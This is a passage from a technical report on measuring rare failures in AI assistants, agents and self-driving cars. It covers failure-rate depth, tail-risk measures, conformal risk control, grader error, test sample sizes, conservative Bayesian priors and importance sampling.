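B is ten times more reliable than A if mild failures count, but A is a hundred times more reliable than B if only severe failures count. A developer who picks the severity threshold after seeing the results could advertise either system as more reliable. Fixing the threshold before the test prevents this, and publishing the depth at several thresholds lets readers choose which one to use.

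Choosing between A and B requires knowing how much worse a severe failure is than a mild one. If a severe failure is about 92 times worse, the two systems do equal harm on average. If a mild failure has a weight of 0.25 and a severe one has a weight of 1, B does only about an eighth as much harm as A. But if a mild failure is a badly formatted file and a severe one is a deleted database, most operators would put the ratio far above 92 and choose A.

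### The unit of exposure

In Zhao's example, the unit counted is a conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, goes to a human, gives up or reaches a limit on the number of turns. The tester has to specify which of these endings are failures and what the assistant remembers from one conversation to the next.

The depth per response isn't enough to calculate the depth per conversation. Suppose that one response in a million is bad and a conversation has ten responses. If bad responses are independent, about one conversation in 100,000 contains one, which is depth 5. But an assistant that misreads a bill may repeat the mistake in its later answers. If bad responses come in runs of five, only about one conversation in 500,000 contains any, which is depth 5.7. A conversation can also turn out well despite a bad response if the assistant corrects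 it in the next turn, or fail without a bad response because nobody settles the dispute.

The same problem arises with vehicles, whose failures can be counted per mile or per hour. A car that fails once in a million miles has depth 6 per mile. At an average of 30 miles an hour, it fails once in about 33,000 hours, which is depth 4.5 per hour. At 15 miles an hour, the depth would be 4.8 per hour, so a slower car with the same failure rate per mile looks more reliable when failures are counted per hour.

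For agents, Zhao suggests that the unit may have to be a whole mission with defined end and reset points. The tester then has to check the steps along the way, because an agent can cause unacceptable side effects and still give a correct final answer.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because the input is rare, or because an ordinary input only occasionally produces a bad output. The elicitation probability q(x) is the probability that prompt x produces a failure. The overall failure rate is the average of q(x) over prompts drawn from the base distribution, so it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of rare failure.

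| | One prompt in a million always fails | Every prompt fails one time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Depth with one response per prompt | 6 | 6 |
| Depth if any failure in 1,000 responses to a prompt counts | 6 | 3 |
| Depth of prompts that fail more than half the time | 6 | No such prompts |

The two systems need different repairs. The developer of the first can block the bad prompt once she finds it, but a user who sends that prompt gains nothing by retrying. In the second, retrying almost always works, but anyone who keeps sampling can eventually get a bad output from any prompt. In practice, some harmful outputs appear only after thousands of samples. A tester can separate the two kinds of failure by using the elicitation probability as the risk score.

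The wording of a request is another source of variation. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the formatting of prompts and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, varied by up to 76 percentage points. A tester who tries only one wording of each request can therefore miss failures that users would encounter with other wordings. To estimate how likely those failures are, she also needs to know how often people use each wording.

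Kelly and colleagues combined repeated tries with changes of wording and content in Humanity's First Exam. They began with simple questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and expanded each into a family of four closely related questions, for a total of 136 families. The five best models, which got 96 to 98 percent right on single tries, succeeded at least once in every family. When consistency was required, their scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent and averaged 85.8. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. Measured as depth, the five models fell from about 1.5 on single tries to 0.85 when consistency was required.

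This drop could come from rare inputs, rare outputs or both. A model that always failed on the same 3 percent of questions would fail on 16 of the 544, and if those were all in different families, it would have a perfect record in 88 percent of families. A model that failed at random on 3 percent of all tries would get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time. An operator would want to know the cause, because repeating the question and taking the majority answer would help only the second model.

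Whether to require consistency depends on the use. Someone who asks a question once cares about the single-try rate. A company that runs the same task every night without supervision needs every run to succeed, so its failure rate is closer to the stricter figure.

### The score at a given depth, or the average beyond it

With a graded score, the tester can report the tail quantile or the average score beyond it. In finance these are called the *value at risk* and the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Both use a level β = 1 − 10⁻ᵈ, where d is the depth, so depth 4 corresponds to β = 0.9999.

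- Tail quantile: q(β) = the smallest r for which P(R(X) ≤ r) ≥ β
- Conditional value at risk: CVaR(β) = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from β to 1

At depth 4, CVaR is the average score over the worst 1 in 10,000 scenarios. In the next example, the risk score is the loss in dollars, and all three systems lose $100 in the scenarios just short of depth 4.

| | Losses in the worst 1 in 10,000 | Tail quantile at depth 4 | CVaR at depth 4 |
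|---|---|---|---|
| System C | $100 every time | $100 | $100 |
| System D | $100 in 99 cases of 100, $1 million in the other | $100 | $10,099 |
| System E | $10,099 every time | $100 | $10,099 |

The tail quantile is the same for all three systems because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that quantiles often underestimate tail risk for this reason. CVaR distinguishes C from the other two but is the same for D and E, even though a business might survive many losses of $10,099 and fail after a single loss of $1 million.

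CVaR is also harder to estimate. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that testers least often observe the events that determine it. System D loses $1 million in one of every million scenarios, so a test of 100,000 scenarios has a 90 percent chance of missing that loss. If the test misses it, the tester would report a CVaR of about $100.

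The two measures also need different kinds of score. A tail quantile only needs scores that can be ranked from better to worse. CVaR averages the scores, so the distances between them must also be meaningful. Dollars meet that condition, but a severity scale from 1 to 5 usually doesn't, because nobody has established that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

### Guarantees about the tail

Several methods turn a sample of scored outputs into a guarantee about these quantities without assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) sorts the observed scores and uses their ranks to calculate upper limits on the quantiles. A limit on the whole quantile curve also gives a limit on CVaR, since CVaR is an average of quantiles.

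*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2023) uses this to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The developer picks a risk measure, a maximum acceptable risk α and an error probability δ. The method calculates an upper bound on each candidate prompt's risk and keeps the prompts whose bound is below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt it keeps has a risk below α.

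Zollo and colleagues compared 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries. They required 95 percent confidence that at least 92.5 percent of responses would score no higher than 0.05 for toxicity. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit on new data. Its response at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster. The most helpful prompt that had met the requirement stayed within the limit.

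Conformal tail risk control, the method of Chen and colleagues, filters a model's outputs and leaves its prompt alone. It works in four steps:

1. Generate several responses to each test prompt, and have both an automatic scorer and human raters judge them.
2. For each possible cutoff on the automatic score, find the worst human rating among the responses below the cutoff, prompt by prompt.
3. Estimate the CVaR of those worst ratings and add a margin for sampling error.
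4. Choose the highest cutoff at which the result, there and at every lower cutoff, stays within α.

In use, the system draws responses until one scores below the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is badly wrong, because the human ratings determine the cutoff. With a poor scorer, the system just has to draw more responses. In the experiments, though, scores from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify replaced the human ratings.

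All three methods assume that the test scenarios are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in use. Chen and colleagues' theorem also holds only as the number of rated prompts approaches infinity. Zollo and colleagues extend their method to cases where the mix of inputs changes but the quality of the response to any given input doesn't. They tested the extension on the median toxicity score for deliberately harmful queries. The uncorrected upper bound failed because it was 0.00078, slightly below the measured 0.00083. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the measured value.

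Later methods change some of these conditions. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly, but its guarantee requires losses that only rise or only fall as the control parameter increases, and data whose order carries no information. The 2026 work on adversarially robust control drops the assumption of a stable distribution by adjusting the system as results come in. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) reports that the bounds in Snell and colleagues' approach often overestimate the risk. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but it can lead a developer to reject a good system.

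These experiments are all shallow. The 92.5th percentile is depth 1.1, and Chen and colleagues went no further than the 90th, which is depth 1. One reason is the limited number of ratings. With 3,500 ratings and 95 percent confidence, the simplest bound Chen and colleagues consider has a margin of 2.3 percentage points, so beyond the 97.7th percentile, or depth 1.6, it only gives the highest score the scale allows. Sharper bounds go somewhat deeper, but no formula can supply information about scenarios that aren't in the sample.

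### When the grader is wrong

A guarantee of this kind applies to the scores the grader gave, and graders make mistakes. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Take a grader that catches every failure but wrongly flags one good output in 1,000.

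| True failure rate | True depth | Measured depth | Share of flagged cases that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1.96 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2.70 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 2.96 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 3.00 | 1% |
| None | No limit | 3.00 | 0% |

With this grader, the reported depth will never be much above 3, however good the system is, and a developer who improves the system from depth 4 to depth 5 will see almost no change in the reported depth. Missed failures raise the reported depth. If there were no false alarms, a grader that missed half of all failures would add 0.3 to it, and one that missed nine in ten would add 1.

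The two error rates can be very different. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4, a model several generations old, judged plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of 55 valid ones. Newer judges do better. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, a model judge agreed with the majority of three people on about 90 percent of the sampled items, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. But an agreement rate doesn't separate false alarms from misses, and a grader that wrongly flags even 1 percent of good outputs can't show a depth beyond 2.

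A graded threshold also depends on the grader. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on thirteen qualities, such as sentiment. The averaged scores ranked the texts reliably on most qualities, but the levels of the scores were less reliable. One model may rate a case severity 3 and another may rate it severity 2, which changes the measured depth even if both rank the cases the same way.

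The most useful remedy is to recheck the flagged cases. In a test of a million scenarios with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, the grader in the table would flag about 1,010 outputs, few enough for people to read. If they correctly identify the ten real failures, the measured depth is 5.

But reviewers make mistakes too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on clinical examinations for British doctors, which found that differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass/fail result in 25. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one in 25 of the 1,000 false alarms, they would report 50 failures instead of ten, and the depth would be 4.3.

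Rechecking flagged cases also doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the million or so outputs that passed included ten failures, a random audit of 1,000 of those outputs would have about a 1 percent chance of finding one. Testing the grader on known failures and counting how many it flags is more efficient, but the result is informative only to the extent that those failures resemble the ones not yet found.

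A second model can recheck far more cases than people can. If their mistakes were independent, two graders that each wrongly flag one good output in 1,000 would both flag the same good output only once in a million, but graders' mistakes usually aren't independent. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found that model judges from the same developer's family had more similar patterns of accuracy than those from different families. A checker from another developer is therefore a better choice, though Zhao warns that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share.

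A tester who knows both error rates can also rearrange the formula to calculate the true failure rate, p = (m − f)/(s − f). At these depths, she would have to know the error rates very precisely. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and f is one in 1,000, overestimating f by 1 percent reduces the corrected rate to zero, and underestimating f by 1 percent doubles the corrected rate. To measure f that precisely, she would need about ten million outputs that she already knew to be good.

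Where possible, it is better to choose a failure that a program can check exactly, as Eshra and colleagues did by counting the tokens in a response. Many serious failures, such as misleading advice, can't be checked this way, so the tester should measure the grader's error rates before setting a target. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about model judges after one of its own experiments failed, and says that pass marks test nothing if they are set without measuring the judge's noise.

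### The case against a single number

Rabanser and colleagues argue that even an accurately measured success rate cannot describe an agent's reliability. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, found four recurring dimensions of reliability, and measure these with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, choice and order of actions, and cost over five runs |
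| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Success with tool faults, altered interfaces or reworded instructions, relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | How well its stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, and average severity of violations |

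They applied the metrics to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and to 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The latest results are in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All the newly added models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8 percent and a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5 percent and 0.84 on the other.

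A single ranking would hide a lot about the agents on the tracker's leaderboard. The most accurate agent, at 80 percent, is third in overall reliability. Its stated confidence separates its successes from its failures only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.54 where guessing would score 0.5. The second-place agent breaks a rule in 6 percent of tasks and the third-place agent in only 1 percent, but the overall score leaves out safety, so this doesn't affect their order.

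These metrics measure something different from depth. The agent in last place completes only 16.7 percent of its tasks, yet its results are more consistent than those of ten others, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. The severity score averages over violations only, so an agent that stopped committing minor violations but kept committing severe ones would score worse despite committing fewer violations. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report how often violations occur, and multiply that frequency by the severity score to get a safety score.

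In *New Paper*, their account for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in principle that a sufficiently accurate agent wouldn't need any of this. But they estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy (depth 3 to 5), and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. The agents on their leaderboard are at depth 0.7 or less. At that level, an operator gains a lot from knowing which tasks an agent will fail on, because she can give those tasks to people.

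The profile also depends on definitions and graders. The preprint's formula for consistent results scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. Under the corrected formula, (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24, and nearly all the agents had better safety scores on the 26 than on the full set. A language model decides whether an agent has broken a rule. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean tasks, those errors would account for about half the violations recorded for an agent with a 2 percent violation rate, and all of them for an agent with a 1 percent rate.

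## How deep direct testing can reach

Once a tester has fixed the base distribution and the definition of failure, she can measure depth by direct sampling. She draws scenarios from the base distribution, runs the system on each and counts the failures. She needs no theory of how failures arise, but each extra unit of depth takes ten times as many tests.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the system fails in a share p of scenarios. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bound with 95 percent confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

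(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A run of 300,000 clean tests therefore gives a bound of 1 in 100,000, or depth 5. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula for test driving, with distance in place of n. The standard's example uses only 67 percent confidence, which lowers the 3 in the formula to 1.1. Using 99 percent confidence would raise it to 4.6.

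The 95 percent confidence level means that a system worse than the bound would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a system that passed is 95 percent likely to be better than the bound. If a developer submitted only systems worse than the bound, for example, every system that passed would still be worse than the bound.

To be likely to pass, a system has to be much better than the claim. One that fails once in 100,000 scenarios has a 5 percent chance of passing 300,000 tests without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, it must fail only once in about 2.8 million, a failure rate 28 times lower than the test can show. A tester can make the test easier to pass by allowing one failure, which raises the bound to 4.7/n, or two, which raises it to 6.3/n. She has to choose the number before testing starts.

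When scores are graded, the largest score in the test gives a matching upper bound on the tail quantile. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) derives this bound for computer models of plants such as nuclear power stations. One score falls below the quantile at level γ with probability γ, so all N do with probability γᴺ. The largest score therefore lies above the quantile with confidence 1 − γᴺ. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes 59 samples for the 95th percentile and 2,995 for the 99.9th. After testing 2,995 scenarios, for example, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the score at depth 3 is no higher than the worst she saw.

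The largest value in a sample is a safe upper limit on the 95th percentile but a poor estimate of it. Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 samples of 58 values each from a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.7. The largest value exceeded 27.7 in 949 of the samples, as the formula predicts, but it ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. Future scores can also exceed the largest value. In an initial sample it was 45.0, and 224 of the 1,000 later samples contained a higher value.

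### How many tests each depth needs

Estimating the failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. If the failure rate is p, the expected number of failures in n tests is np. For rare failures, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1/√(np). A standard error of 10 percent of the rate therefore requires about 100 failures, which would take about 10 million tests at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

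| Depth | Tests for a 95% bound, no failures | Tests for a 95% bound, one failure | Tests for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 46 | 900 |
| 2 | 299 | 473 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 2,995 | 4,700 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 10 million |
| 6 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 100 million |
| 9 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 100 billion |

If a chatbot response costs one cent to produce and grade, a clean run to depth 6 costs $30,000 and one to depth 9 costs $30 million. If each test is an agent task that costs a dollar, a clean run to depth 6 costs $3 million. These figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes. Because of these costs, testers turn to methods that need fewer samples, such as importance sampling.

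### What breaks the calculation

The table assumes that every test is an independent draw from the base distribution, that the system doesn't change during testing, and that the tester decided in advance when to stop. When one of these assumptions is false, the result usually looks better than it should.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study the first assumption with a model that adds one number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of a clean run becomes

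(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals p, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the tester needs about ten times as many tests for the same bound. When λ is 1, either every test fails or none does, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − p, however many tests there are. A system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 would then have a probability of just under 0.9999 of passing every test.

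Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that failures cluster. In the worst case consistent with her beliefs, her confidence in the system rises with the first clean tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero. If the clean run is long enough, faulty testing, such as tests that are too easy or a checker that misses failures, explains it better than a very low failure rate does. The effect depends on her ruling out a fault-free system. In preliminary results, allowing for that possibility made the effect much smaller.

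Reusing prompts is a common way to lose statistical independence when testing language models. A tester who samples 300 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has 300,000 responses, but only 1,000 draws from the base distribution. If one prompt in 10,000 always fails, she has a 90 percent chance of including no such prompt, and sampling more responses won't help. Her bound on the share of such prompts is 3 in 1,000, not the 1 in 100,000 that 300,000 independent draws would give. Prompts that the developer has already used to improve the system are even worse, because they no longer represent the prompts users will send.

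*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Under that rule, a developer may be tempted to respond to a failure by fixing the fault, declaring a new version and starting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix achieved nothing. In their example, 4,602 clean tests are enough for 99 percent confidence that the next 46 will pass. After one failure, the required total rises to 9,229.

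Stopping when the results look good has a similar effect. If a system's failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 scenarios, each attempt at 300,000 tests has a 5 percent chance of finishing without a failure. A developer who restarts after every failure, without changing the system, has a better than even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts. If the developer reports only that run, it looks like proof of depth 5. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a test once it has failed.

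A sequential test, which has rules for checking results as they arrive, avoids this problem. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that at 99 percent confidence, the best-known version can finish sooner than a clean run only if the tester accepts more than about a 92 percent chance of rejecting a good system. Its main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to start again after a failure.

### From aircraft software to robotaxis

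In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone could not demonstrate the reliability demanded of some critical software. Littlewood and Strigini called such requirements "ultra-high". To show a rate of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the clean-run formula requires three billion hours of operation without failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

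In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives RAND's figure for showing a 20 percent improvement as about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance.

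In 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million miles autonomously. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that the total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter.

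That is enough to measure injury rates. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, so the standard error of Waymo's own rate is only about 7 percent. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. It covered about 50 million miles, or about 64 Waymo crashes, so the standard error of its Waymo rate is about 12 percent. The larger uncertainty in both comparisons is whether the human drivers faced the same roads and conditions.

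Deaths are harder to test because they are rarer. At the 2013 human rate, there would be about three in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to claim that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than the average driver, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that they are ten times safer would require 2.75 billion miles without a death, which would take another 12 years to reach at the current pace.

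The total also combines many software versions. If a version stays unchanged for one quarter and drives 50 million miles without a death, the bound for that version is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. An empty car can't kill a passenger, so the death rate over all miles understates a passenger's risk per mile.

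### Testing chosen scenarios

Carmakers mostly reject driving until they have enough data, because it is expensive and dangerous. They prefer to build difficult scenarios in simulators or on test tracks. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the statistics of such tests, object that nobody can say when to stop. A scenario's parameters have too many combinations to test them all, so testers aim to cover a grid, but how finely they divide a continuous quantity such as speed is arbitrary. A sensible stopping rule would have to depend on the residual risk, which coverage doesn't measure.

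Chosen scenarios aren't always better at finding faults either. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with a simple model, in which a vehicle has one fault that developers will fix if a test exposes it. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, the fault affects one in 1,000 scenarios of a single type, and the tester can afford 10,000 tests. If she divides them equally, 100 tests go to the faulty type, and she has a 9.5 percent chance of finding the fault. With random sampling, her chance depends on how common that type is:

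| Share of the faulty type in real traffic | Failure rate in use | Chance of finding the fault with equal division | Chance with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 9.5% | 86% |

Equal division is better at finding the rare fault, but random sampling is much better at finding the fault that would cause 2,000 times as many failures.

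Simulation makes millions of tests practical, but the simulator may be wrong. In another example from the same paper, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4 percent. After some improvement, a simulator passes a check that its rate is within two percentage points of the real one. The tester then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83 percent, give or take 0.15. The extra runs reduce the sampling error but not the possible two-point gap. A gap that large also makes the simulator useless for claims much beyond depth 1.7. For rarer failures, a small real sample will usually contain none, leaving almost nothing to check the simulator against.

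### Adding earlier evidence

A tester who can't run enough tests may have other reasons to trust the system. Bayesian statistics lets her combine those reasons with the test results. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. But a run without failures provides little information about very low failure rates, so her conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which she may have chosen for convenience.

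Conservative Bayesian inference asks her to state only what she can justify. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used in 2020, she gives a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim she wants to make, that the rate is at most b. For a clean run, that prior essentially puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above b. Her confidence after n clean tests is then at least

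θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95 percent gives n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(b − ε). For cars, let b be the death rate for human drivers and ε be one hundredth of that.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death to show it is as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

RAND's answer was 275 million miles, so the method saves driving only if the assessor is already at least about 50 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than people. In the last row, the result comes entirely from the prior. The method also can't support any bound below ε, however many miles the car drives without a failure. When failures do occur, it requires much more driving than RAND's method. With 43 deaths and 90 percent prior confidence, supporting the claim of a 20 percent improvement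 takes 79 billion miles, about 16 times RAND's figure for the same claim.

Choosing a prior for convenience can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, with no evidence to justify the reduction. In Salako and Muhammad's 2025 example, a claim needs 4,602 clean tests under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. They then keep only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and higher. Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the same claim needs 46,861 clean tests. The difference of about 42,000 tests comes from assuming that the prior is a smooth curve.

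The result therefore depends on where θ comes from. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues suggests basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it doesn't rely on machine learning. The assessor would estimate θ from the fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, that proved free of dangerous faults after long use, and lower the estimate if the records are doubtful. Simulated driving without failures could raise it. A developer's general confidence in the product wouldn't be valid evidence for θ, and neither would test results that the assessor will also count in n.

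Evidence from an earlier version or another city can also help, but only if the assessor is nearly certain that the evidence carries over. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95 percent claim with θ at 90 percent. If she is 99 percent confident that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If she is only 80 percent confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because she has no separate evidence that the new one meets the goal.

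The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides when to override a car's driving software. If the monitor's logs count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even an analysis meant to be cautious can produce a dangerously optimistic claim.

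Betschinske and colleagues advise against informative priors until there is an accepted way to derive them, since small software changes can make experience with earlier systems misleading. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to release a product, but the conservative calculation is still useful for checking someone else's claim, because it shows how much prior confidence the claim requires. Suppose a chatbot's developer claims a failure rate of at most one in a million after 300,000 clean tests. Even if ε is close to zero, 95 percent confidence in that claim requires a prior confidence θ of about 93 percent. It is hard to see what evidence would justify that figure for a language model, because its developers can't verify its behaviour as they would a simple braking circuit's.

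## Oversampling failures and correcting for it

In direct sampling, nearly all tests use scenarios the system handles well. A tester who has some idea where the failures lie can test there more often, then correct the result for the oversampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a thousand tests, but it can also give a precise-looking answer that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

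### How the correction works

The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution, which she chooses because it contains many failures. Write b(x) for the probability of scenario x under the base distribution and g(x) for its probability under the proposal. Each scenario gets a weight, w(x) = b(x)/g(x), so one that the proposal makes 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth as much. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

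p̂ = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × w(xᵢ)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With a graded score, F is 1 when the score exceeds the threshold, and p̂ estimates the exceedance probability.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. The average value of one term is Σ g(x) × F(x) × b(x)/g(x). The two g(x) cancel, leaving Σ b(x) × F(x), which is the failure rate under the base distribution. This works only if the proposal can produce every failure that the base distribution can. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states this condition for the general case. The tester can also estimate the failure rate under a different base distribution without new tests, by replacing b(x) with that distribution's probabilities.

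Suppose an assistant reads invoices, and 2 in 100,000 of them use two currencies. It misreads half of these and reads all the others correctly, so its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester samples from a proposal in which half the invoices use two currencies, so each two-currency invoice has a weight of 0.00002/0.5, or 0.00004. In 1,000 tests she sees about 250 failures. Their weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.00001.

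Since every failure has the same weight, the only uncertainty is in how many of the 1,000 tests fail. The standard error is about 5.5 percent of the failure rate, or 0.02 units of depth. Direct sampling would need about 33 million tests to reach the same standard error.

An even better proposal would pick only the invoices that the assistant misreads, in their natural proportions. The assistant would then fail every test, every weight would equal the failure rate, and a single test would give the exact answer. But to build this proposal, the tester would need to know all the failures and the failure rate itself, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out. Practical methods approximate it.

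### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Now suppose the assistant also misreads every handwritten invoice, and that one in 10,000 invoices is handwritten. The true failure rate is then 11 in 100,000, or depth 3.96. The tester doesn't know about this problem, and only one in 100,000 draws from her proposal is a handwritten invoice.

In 99 percent of runs, her 1,000 tests include no handwritten invoice. She then reports a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is eleven times too low, with a standard error of 5.5 percent. In the other 1 percent of runs, she usually draws a single handwritten invoice. Its weight is 0.0001/0.00001, or 10, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, about 90 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly report depth 5 for a system at depth 4.

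*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) mathematically analyses the case where a proposal covers only one of two important failure regions. The samples all land near that region, so the measured error looks small, and the estimate can settle far below the true value even though the method is unbiased.

A common precaution, called a defensive mixture, is to draw a share λ of the tests from the base distribution and the rest from the proposal. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, which limits how far one surprising failure can distort the estimate. With λ at 10 percent, the weight of a handwritten invoice falls from 10 to 5.3, and the standard error for two-currency invoices rises only from 5.5 to 5.9 percent. But the chance of missing the handwritten invoices altogether is still 98 percent.

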